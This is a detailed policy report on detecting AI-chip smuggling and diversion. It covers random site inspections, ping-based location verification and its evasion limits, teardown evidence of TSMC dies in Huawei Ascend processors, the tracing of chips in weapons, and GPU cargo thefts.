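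A slow test can therefore save time overall. If starting a server and checking its signatures takes ten minutes, 29 servers take just under five hours. If reading a label and looking for signs of tampering takes two minutes but reveals only one replica in ten, the 299 checks take about ten hours.

Those 299 checks may also be much less likely to expose the fraud than the formula suggests, because an inspector's mistakes may not be independent. If q is 10% because the inspector has only a one-in-ten chance of knowing what to look for, the chance of exposing the fraud can never exceed 10%, however many servers the sample includes.

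The sample must also be random. If the manager leads the inspector to the front row, f is the share of replicas in that row, which might be zero. The inspector should draw serial numbers from the full export list and ask to see those servers, including any that are supposedly in another building or away for repair. At small sites, the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary because it doesn't account for the inspector never testing the same server twice. If ten of a site's 100 servers are replicas, the formula gives 29 checks for a 95% chance of detection, but 25 are enough.

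Small diversions will often escape detection. With 29 perfect checks, a smuggler willing to accept a 50% risk of exposure could replace about 2.4% of the servers, or roughly 200 out of 8,300. At the price assumed earlier, those would be worth $60 million, a small fraction of the $2.5 billion in the indictment. Sampling is much better at preventing one company from sending nearly everything to China than at protecting every server.

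Even a perfect inspection shows only where the servers were that day. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the smuggler passed an inspection with real chips and then shipped them out. To catch this, inspectors have to come back without warning, or BIS has to keep asking the owner to produce chips at short notice. A request for a missing chip will expose the diversion if the embassy tests each chip and the owner can't bring any back from China in time. If a company has diverted half its stock, five requests give a 97% chance of asking for at least one missing chip, and if it has diverted a tenth, 29 requests give a 95% chance. Over a year, 29 requests would mean one about every 13 days. Repeated visits cost much more, and in CSET's simulations they never found more diverted chips per dollar than remote checks that time a chip's replies.

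## Can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A trusted server can prove that a running chip is within a certain distance by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be near. This method, called ping-based location verification, can confirm, for example, that a chip is still in Southeast Asia. It is much worse at finding a chip that has disappeared, because the new owner can delay the reply or keep the chip off the internet.

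A remote location check has a major advantage over a site visit because it can run every day. A smuggler who shipped AI chips from Malaysia to China after an inspection would have to explain why the chips had stopped responding.

### How timing limits distance

Suppose a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends a challenge to a chip at distance d. The challenge travels d, the chip takes some time to prepare its reply, and the reply travels d back. If v is the signal's speed and RTT (the round-trip time) is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, then

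RTT ≥ 2d/v + processing time

The RTT is usually longer than this minimum because cables take detours and network equipment holds messages up. Rearranging gives the greatest possible distance:

d ≤ v × (RTT − processing time) / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most about 100 km. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus says a signal needs about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States.

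A verifier that subtracts too much processing time will underestimate how far away the chip could be. If it allows 5 milliseconds for a calculation that the owner can finish in 3, the chip could be 200 km farther away than the formula indicates. Subtracting nothing is safest, because the resulting limit is looser but still true. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre and allow about 150 km per millisecond, so a verifier who suspects a government of cheating should use that figure.

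### A chip that should be in Singapore

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in a Singapore data centre, 20 km from a landmark. The signal needs only 0.2 milliseconds for the round trip, but network delays and the chip's own processing mean the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. Even without subtracting these delays, the verifier knows that the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. This rules out China but doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within that distance.

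Now suppose the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Its reply can't reach the landmark until at least 26 milliseconds after the challenge is sent by fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light. The owner could leave a computer in Singapore to relay the challenge to Shenzhen. An ordinary attestation check would miss this, but a timing check would catch it because the message still has to make the trip.

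A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it might be in Shenzhen with a good connection or in Singapore with a bad one. A second landmark in Hong Kong, some 30 km from Shenzhen, would catch a careless smuggler, because a reply within a millisecond would prove that the chip wasn't in Singapore, but a careful one would delay the replies to Hong Kong. Owners can always make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that added delay widens the area where the chip might be, which can itself be grounds for suspicion.

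A missing reply proves even less, since the chip may be switched off, broken or behind a firewall. It can still help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose that 1% of a million chips have been diverted and never reply, and that 5% of the others are silent in a given week for innocent reasons. About 17% of the silent chips (10,000 of 59,500) would then be diverted. Picking a chip at random from that group would be about 17 times as likely to turn up a diverted one as picking from the whole million.

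The timing must be more precise when a restricted country is closer. IAPS distinguishes locating a chip anywhere from the easier problem of showing that it isn't in a restricted country. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so even a reply that takes 12 milliseconds rules it out. Taiwan is much harder because the mainland is about 130 km away at the strait's narrowest point, where a landmark on the coast would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds.

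### Why the chip itself has to sign

Timing measures the distance to whatever produces the signature. If the secret key were on the server's main processor, the owner could send the GPUs to Shenzhen and leave a cheap server in Singapore to reply. The key therefore has to stay inside the GPU, and the GPU has to sign a fresh challenge each time.

Most GPUs can't communicate over the internet by themselves. In a later IAPS design, based partly on interviews with seven academics, the main processor handles the connection but only relays messages that the GPU has signed. The design has seven steps:

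1. The operator sets up landmarks at verified places, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping each other to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network.
3. The chip's owner opens the firewall to the landmarks.
4. The chip identifies itself with a certificate from its maker and makes an encrypted connection to one landmark, which alerts others nearby.
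5. Each landmark times about 20 pings and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay.
6. The system converts the times into distances and finds the area that fits all of them.
7. It repeats the measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

The chip could also do the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that contacts a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, works out its own position and then certifies only that it is in a permitted area. This would reveal less about the owner's business, but the landmark then has to sign its messages too. Best warns that in a private data centre, the owner can set up impostors of well-known servers nearby, and the chip will calculate that it is a few milliseconds from the real ones.

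### From circles to a place on the map

Timing from one landmark places the chip somewhere within a circle around it. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay, who also fingerprinted GPUs by their timing, tried this with a rented GPU and public measurement servers. The timings fitted the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world, so the method would expose many false claims but could miss some.

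Circles based on the physical limit are large because internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route. Step 2 of the IAPS design shrinks them by using measured delays. If signals on a local network typically cover only 60 km per millisecond of round-trip time, the system can set the radius for a 20-millisecond reply at 1,200 km instead of 2,000 km. IAPS suggests setting the distance limit for each delay so that about 95% of the measured distances fall within it.

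Unlike the circles set by the physical limit, the smaller circles can exclude the chip's true position. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, and the errors of four landmarks are independent, at least one circle will be wrong about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4). The calculation therefore has to tolerate an occasional circle that disagrees with the rest. Repeating the measurements removes errors from brief congestion, but not those from a cable route that always detours through another country.

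European research cited by IAPS used 80 landmarks to locate computers with a median error under 100 km. A US test with 450 landmarks was similarly precise. Half of the errors in each test were larger than the median, and neither test involved AI chips whose owners wanted to hide them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relying on a report in Tech Times, says that CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres.

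### Why not use satellites?

Satellite positioning and estimates from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers are far more precise than timing pings. But accuracy is only one of CSET's four criteria for a location check, which should also be hard to fool, be repeatable and give evidence that an outsider can verify. The table applies these criteria to the three main ways of locating a chip remotely, with accuracy ranges from IAPS's 2024 report.

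| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Weak, since the chip reports a position that others can't check | About 3 to 100 m in good conditions | Weak | Good where the antenna has a signal |
| Network-based estimates | Weak, since they rely on network data that the owner can influence | About 50 to 500 m in most cities, using radio signals | Weak | Good, if someone keeps the maps current |
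| Pings | Good, since the landmark measures the time and checks the signature | About 10 to 1,000 km | Better, but depends on the key and the landmarks | Good while the chip is online |

Ordinary satellite positioning signals are easy to imitate with equipment that IAPS estimates costs about $200. They may also fail to get through a data centre's roof. Near sensitive borders, where pings are too imprecise, IAPS suggests supplementing them with signed signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. The signature proves that the message came from Galileo, but someone also has to make sure that the antenna is next to the chip.

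Network-based methods estimate a chip's location from the networks around it. An internet address roughly indicates the country, but a virtual private network can change the address. Signals from phone masts and Wi-Fi routers give a more precise location, but IAPS expects the chip would need at least an antenna to use them. Borza of Synopsys says someone would also have to map all those transmitters, and that Google's old map of Wi-Fi hotspots is now badly out of date.

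In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, concluded that only pings and physical inspections meet all four of its criteria. Other methods, including inventory software, fell short. The researchers recommend a central ping system, with a few inspections to follow up its leads. They expect the system to catch some smugglers and raise costs for others, but they think people debating it have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

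Avellar and Grunewald of IAPS are more optimistic than CSET. They rate pings as highly effective, the same rating they give site visits, and consider them much less intrusive. CSET's caution seems better supported for now, because nobody has published a large trial of pings against people trying to cheat. The practical advice is similar, since IAPS also recommends site visits when pings reveal something odd.

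The two groups disagree about who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET wants an independent operator certified by BIS, because a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest. CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise each seller could assume that somebody else was tracking it.

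### What would it cost?

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same 2024 report, put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmarks at another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the higher one covers a much denser network. CNAS thought about a million controlled chips had been exported by 2023. Spread over that many chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, a tiny fraction of a chip's price.

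Those estimates leave out the work of following up false alarms. If a million chips replied each day and one in 1,000 gave a misleading result, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate every day. Waiting for a consistent pattern over several days, as IAPS recommends, would remove most of them.

CSET modelled what pings and physical inspections would cost, and how many diverted chips each could be expected to find, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET also found that pings scale better as the number of chips grows.

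If a visit to a data centre costs roughly $10,000, then $12.5 million pays for 1,250 visits a year. The same sum pays for IAPS's most expensive landmark network, which can check every connected chip daily. Another 100,000 chips would hardly change the cost of the landmarks, but would mean more buildings to visit.

The result still depends on assumptions about how many chips smugglers divert, what a visit costs and how often each method detects a missing chip. Running the model millions of times shows whether the ranking holds when those assumptions vary within the ranges the researchers chose. If smugglers found a cheap way to fake replies, the ping system would find few chips, however much was spent on it. Inspections can also produce stronger evidence, because an inspector who opens a supposed GPU server and finds no GPUs has evidence for a prosecutor, while a chip that doesn't reply is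 only a lead. CSET's plan to combine the methods takes account of this difference, and it would let companies try different approaches before BIS made any of them compulsory.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary form of location checking has worked on Nvidia's H100. AI Frontiers suggests that a firmware update would be enough to add it, without redesigning the chip. A prototype can show that a chip is able to sign and return a timed challenge, but not how many false alarms a million chips in ordinary data centres would cause.

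### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a monitoring service that can help to locate its GPUs. It announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. In the announcement, Nvidia listed measurements of power use, workload, memory bandwidth, overheating, errors and the state of the connections between GPUs. Most of these are meant to help engineers keep expensive hardware in use.

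The service adds two kinds of evidence about a chip's identity and location. One is attestation, as Nvidia explained in May 2026, and the other is communication delay. Avellar and Grunewald describe Nvidia's location technology as estimating a chip's position from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes also reports, in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, that the service combines server data with delay.

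According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the service now accepts older GPU models, including the A100, that it used to reject. But Voltgrid News reports that attestation within Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For older chips, including the H100s that smugglers moved in Operation Gatekeeper, the service would therefore have to rely on data that the GPU hasn't signed. The agent runs on the owner's computer, so a dishonest owner could presumably alter unsigned data before sending it.

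On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Several of the countries where they operate are on BIS's list of places with a high risk of diversion. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

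The November announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no total for Nvidia's installed GPUs, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of them the tool covers. Tavenner cites an estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 that is more than four times the number the tool monitors.

The requirement gives buyers a reason to cooperate. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Smugglers have less reason to cooperate. NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* describes a dashboard of the servers a customer has enrolled. If a company bought 8,000 GPUs, enrolled 6,000 and sold the rest to China, the dashboard could show no problem. To find the missing 2,000, somebody would have to compare the dashboard with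 the sales records, which is difficult when the chips have passed through several resellers. A chip registry would make the gap obvious.

Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The same article quotes Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a chip-tracking bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could build what the bill required. Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

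### How smugglers might respond

A smuggler with enough money could use a private fibre line, which is faster than the verifier expects because it avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. If the system treats a 20-millisecond delay as 1,200 km, a chip on a direct line could be up to 2,000 km away. A private line can't defeat the strict physical limit, because no line is faster than light. For countries far from China, the verifier can use that limit. Near a border it needs more landmarks, with good connections to the networks that data centres use. IAPS thinks that private lines would be impractical for most smugglers who aren't backed by a government.

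An attacker who controls a landmark doesn't need a fast line, because the landmark can report a false time. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes signed pings and a calculation that still works when some landmarks report false times. Such calculations can work because a false distance usually won't fit the others. One of the 169 measurement stations that responded to Alpay and Alpay reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location, and their calculation discarded it. The defence fails if an attacker controls too many landmarks. A verifier should also never accept one fast reply alone when other landmarks could confirm it, because a single corrupt landmark could then clear any chip.

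An attacker could also extract the chip's secret key, leave the key in Singapore and move the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying the GPU by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from one GPU to another. As with a PUF, the verifier records the results for many random starting values before the sale, and later has the chip rerun the program with one of those values that hasn't yet been used in a check.

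On 24 rented H200 GPUs, a single run picked the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs picked it every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner made the program just 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, the reply would arrive 29 milliseconds sooner, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. To keep the error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within about one part in 3,000. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster program could weaken the method. They have also not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive years of use, transport and temperature changes. For now, the fingerprint would work better as an occasional test of identity than as the timed reply.

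The simplest way to avoid a ping is to keep the chip offline. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips can't reply during shipping or while in a warehouse, which is when the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly sent theirs to China. A buyer in China can also run the chips on a network with no connection to the landmarks. Location checks therefore need a rule for chips that don't reply. The registry could set a deadline for each chip's first reply and a maximum gap between replies, and IAPS would have owners report when they sell or scrap a chip. Company-1 could perhaps have explained a few weeks of silence by saying its servers were in storage, but it would have struggled to explain why thousands of new servers never came online. An inspector could also have asked to see some of them switched on.

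Tehranipoor describes a different defence, in which neighbouring systems regularly contact each other and can detect when one has been removed. These checks show only that the group is still together, not where it is, so they need no network of landmarks and intrude less on the owner. They would be useful against a thief who takes a few servers from a data centre, but would do little against a smuggler who moves the entire group.

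A chip can also serve a forbidden user without moving. A data centre in Malaysia could keep every GPU in place, reply to each ping within a millisecond and rent the computing power to a company in China. Detecting this requires checks on the data centre's customers, because the chips are where the owner said they were.

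## What can taking a chip apart reveal about export-control evasion?

A teardown, in which analysts take a product apart and identify its components, can often show which company made a chip and roughly when. It works even on a chip that its owner never connects to a network, so it can catch diversion that location checks miss. But it doesn't show how the chip reached its owner, and it rarely proves who broke the law.

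The best-known case concerns Huawei, a Chinese technology company that sells AI processors under the name Ascend. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, because of US export controls. In October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, had found a TSMC die in a recent Ascend processor.

### How analysts identify the foundry

Analysts open the package and photograph the die, as laboratories do when checking for counterfeits, and also measure its transistors and wiring. A name or part number on the die usually identifies the company that designed the chip, not the foundry that made it, so analysts need features that depend on the manufacturing process to identify the foundry.

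TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers several of these, including the stack of metal layers and the type of memory cell. It attributes the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019, to TSMC's N7+ process. Each foundry gives its customers memory cells and standard cells with particular dimensions, so engineers have to redraw a design before another foundry can make it. If several dimensions match those of a chip known to come from TSMC, that is strong evidence that TSMC made the chip being examined.

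Judging a chip by the spacing of its wires alone can make it seem much more advanced than it is. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis opened a teardown laboratory and started with Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that some of the chip's wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, closer together than in Intel's advanced 18A process. However, the chip's transistor density is 38% behind Intel's. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) identifies the chip's manufacturing process as the third 7-nanometre-class generation from SMIC, China's largest foundry.

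| Evidence | What it indicates | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Name or part number on the die | The design house and the design | High, unless someone copied the die |
| Overall layout | Whether two dies share a design | High for the design, low for the foundry |
| Dimensions of transistors, wires and memory cells | The foundry and its process | High if several match a reference sample |
| Design year on the die | The earliest production date | High, but production can continue for years |
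| Markings on the package | The assembly company and date | Moderate, because they are easy to forge |
| Memory parts | The memory's maker and generation | High for the maker, low for the date of sale |

### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

Before the TechInsights finding, reports said that SMIC made Huawei's newer Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes die photographs showing that the 910B had fewer cores than the TSMC-made 910 and differed in other significant ways. These differences showed that Huawei had changed the design, but they were equally consistent with a move to SMIC and a new order from TSMC.

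Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) broke the news on 22 October that TechInsights had taken apart at least one Huawei accelerator and concluded that TSMC made the 910B inside, according to people who had seen TechInsights' unpublished report. Huawei reportedly replied that the 910B did not exist. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not have slipped such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary.

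Huawei appears to have obtained the die in its processor through Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Sophgo had ordered a matching die from TSMC, according to the Reuters sources in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The teardown identified the design and the foundry, but connecting them to Sophgo required knowledge of TSMC's orders.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were at 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei. An August letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company that ordered the chips as its own products in 2023 and 2024, then diverted them to Huawei.

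### How many dies did Huawei get?

The usual estimate is that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies to the design Sophgo ordered. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave Reuters about that figure and said the dies had probably ended up with Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate 2.9 million, which they calculate is enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs, with two. An earlier figure of more than 2 million came from government officials, according to CSIS, a think tank quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

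Taking apart a few processors can't produce such a number, which has to come from orders, production data or sales estimates. Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis put the value of Sophgo's wafers at about $500 million, or roughly $170 per die. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, and each would have had to yield 58 good dies. That is plausible for a die of 650 square millimetres, since about 80 of them fit on a wafer. But these figures don't independently confirm each other, and the House committee's letter doesn't confirm them either, because it cites the same SemiAnalysis article for the $500 million.

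Patel and colleagues also report that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They don't say how many chips were obtained. If there were ten, chosen at random, up to 26% of all Ascends could still have contained SMIC dies, at 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The analysts used whatever chips they could get, not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

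Shipment estimates may explain why TSMC dies were so common. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would need about 2 million dies, so TSMC's 2.9 million could have supplied them all, although Patel and colleagues believe SMIC supplied some.

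### When was it made?

A TSMC die in a Huawei product isn't necessarily evidence of evasion, because TSMC supplied Huawei until September 2020. A newly assembled server could contain an original Ascend 910 from old stock. The 910B's changed layout makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't show when the die was made. Sophgo's 2023 and 2024 orders are much better evidence that TSMC made the dies after the ban.

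The same problem came up with the next processor, the 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses, which only subscribers could read. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that by October TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Because the dies were in several samples, the finding is less likely to reflect one unusual processor.

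Huawei could have assembled the 910C in 2025 from dies that TSMC made earlier. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer production. A matching design is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it, because a foundry can use the same masks for years. An ECID could show when the die was made if analysts could read it and TSMC still had the lot's production date.

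In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC dies within nine months. If they were right, a TSMC die in an Ascend assembled in late 2026 would be much harder to explain as old stock.

The memory is even harder to interpret. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. According to the same source, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. A sale to an ordinary Chinese customer before the deadline could have been lawful, but it could still have broken the rules if the seller knew the memory was for Huawei, which was already under restrictions. A teardown in 2025 would find the same memory whether Samsung had sold it before the deadline or a smuggler had brought it in later.

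Some memory may have reached China inside other products. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe packages that combined HBM with a cheap processor die, which exporters could still send to China. They believe buyers there then removed the memory for reuse. Traces of old solder might reveal this, but a stack without them would look like any other.

### Tracing chips from weapons

Investigators in Ukraine face similar problems with much cheaper chips. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in 2022 that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from US companies. Many were commercial parts that distributors sell in large numbers.

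Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, sends investigators to photograph recovered parts and then asks the manufacturers about them. Suppose a chip carries the date code 2134, which usually means week 34 of 2021, and a lot code. A trace then goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer confirms that the codes are valid and looks up which distributors bought chips from that lot.
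2. Each distributor checks which customers received them.
3. Investigators put the same question to those customers, and continue until they reach the weapon's manufacturer or somebody stops answering.

The date of manufacture is often the easiest thing to determine. In January 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined a North Korean ballistic missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv and documented more than 290 foreign components, about three-quarters of them linked to US companies. It concluded from the newest date codes that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. One recent chip is enough to establish such a limit, however old the others are, provided that its date code is genuine.

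Finding the seller is harder because a manufacturer may split one lot among several distributors, and a distributor may record the part number of each sale but not the lot. Comparing several chips from the same weapon can help. If ten distributors bought from one chip's lot and eight from another's, a small company on both lists is worth investigating, though a large distributor might be on both by coincidence.

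The number of components identified does not measure how often investigators find the company that diverted them. If a chip passed through four companies and each had a 70% chance of supplying a usable record, investigators would complete the trace only 24% of the time (0.7^4). A reliable success rate for real weapons is hard to establish, partly because companies often answer in confidence and investigators tend to pursue the parts with the clearest markings.

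Some weapon makers scrape or sand the markings off chips. The die may still carry a name and part number, but these are the same on every chip of that type. Without the lot code, the manufacturer can't look up the buyer. An ECID could replace the lot code, but many simple chips don't have one, and an explosion may have left the die unreadable.

False markings can be worse than missing ones. Weapon makers under sanctions may buy from the same brokers who sell remarked parts. A 2012 chip with a false 2023 date code would make a missile look newer than it is and could send investigators to a distributor that never handled the chip. Investigators should therefore test important chips for signs of counterfeiting and use more than one component to date a weapon.

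Even when a chip is genuine and fully traced, its manufacturer may not have sold it illegally. A distributor could have sold it lawfully to a Russian customer before the controls of February 2022, or to a washing-machine factory in another country that later resold its surplus. A date code after February 2022 rules out the first explanation but not the second.

### Who broke the law?

TSMC could have broken US rules in two ways, because it needed a licence both to make chips for Huawei and to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this AI design for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion. A teardown can support that argument by showing what the die was built to do. Evidence of what TSMC knew about Huawei would have to come from messages, order forms and witnesses.

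Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion for $500 million worth of wafers. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that month that TSMC was being fined, but the House committee still called the penalty "potential" in a letter in August 2026. TSMC says it is committed to obeying the law and has cooperated with the investigation.

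Other suppliers to Huawei have settled. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives sold to Huawei. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Direct shipments are easier to prove than orders through an intermediary, because the seller's records can identify the customer.

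The Sophgo case also changed what foundries have to check before they ship. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, they must presume that a chip made at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or below is a restricted AI chip, unless one of several exceptions applies. The rule relied on licence requirements in a separate rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would no longer enforce. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that this had reopened the gap Huawei used. The Republican chairman of the House committee also wanted BIS to clarify the rule, but wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

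BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. If BIS has not approved or authorised a chip's designer, foundries now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026), some Chinese companies had avoided the licence requirement by getting an independent packaging or testing company to confirm that their chips were not restricted. Samsung and TSMC have reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers until they get US licences. The delay could also affect phone chips, which companies could previously exempt by showing that they were not for AI.

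## Could a stolen or smuggled chip be made useless?

A maker could design a chip to stop working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Without renewal, a thief or smuggler would have little to sell except parts. Nvidia says its chips contain no such mechanism and should not have one, so the main defences against theft are guards, trackers and serial numbers.

### Chips as cargo

Thieves often take AI hardware on its way to the buyer. On 29 August 2026, a truck made a scheduled pickup in Oakland, California, of six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million and bound for Texas. Authorities identified the truck as belonging to a food transport company, and investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. According to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026), the victim reported the theft 15 days after the pickup, and police had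 announced no arrests by 6 November.

On 21 September, two pallets of RTX 5090 graphics cards worth about $470,000 disappeared from a warehouse at São Paulo's Guarulhos airport. HardverFokusz's *Elloptak két raklapnyi RTX 5090 videokártyát* (2026) describes security footage of two contract forklift drivers moving the pallets out. A third worker recorded the pallets' release in the computer system to get past the checks. One card later appeared on a classified-ads site for 32,000 reais (about $6,000), and its serial number matched the stolen shipment. Police and the airport have identified three employees as suspects, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPUs from Nvidia RTX 5090 stolen $470,000 shipment from Brazil airport*.

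Arrests may come too late to recover the goods. SFist (2025) reports federal charges against six men over thefts worth up to $22 million. These include $7 million worth of Nvidia chips taken from a Californian warehouse in December 2024, the day before they were due at a Supermicro site. The report mentions no recovery of the chips. Los Angeles police did recover $2.7 million worth of stolen bitcoin-mining computers in April 2025, at the airport just before a flight to Hong Kong (Revill, *Los Angeles police recover over $3.9M in stolen cargo*).

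The cargo-security company Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in stolen AI equipment since it began tracking such losses (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). NBC reported more than $100 million in thefts since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The two counts may cover different kinds of equipment.

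Even the larger theft figure is small compared with the scale of smuggling. $150 million would buy 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Rogelberg cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had supplied China with the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. If every stolen chip had gone to China, theft would account for less than 2% of the low estimate. Most smuggled chips probably went to buyers who paid for them and so have no reason to report them missing.

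### What a list of stolen chips can do

If shipping records show which chips were in a stolen shipment, the owner could report their IDs to a shared list. The list works only if honest companies check it before helping the thief or a later buyer.

The first opportunity to stop a listed chip is at resale, when a marketplace could ask for its ID and reject it. The serial number was enough to identify the card from Guarulhos, but a printed number is easy to replace, so a careful buyer would check the chip itself.

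Repair centres can read the ID themselves, but they see only chips that break. At the failure rates cited earlier, 0.45% and 5% a year, about 5 to 50 of every 1,000 stolen chips would need repair each year. Owners who knew their chips were stolen would probably not send them in.

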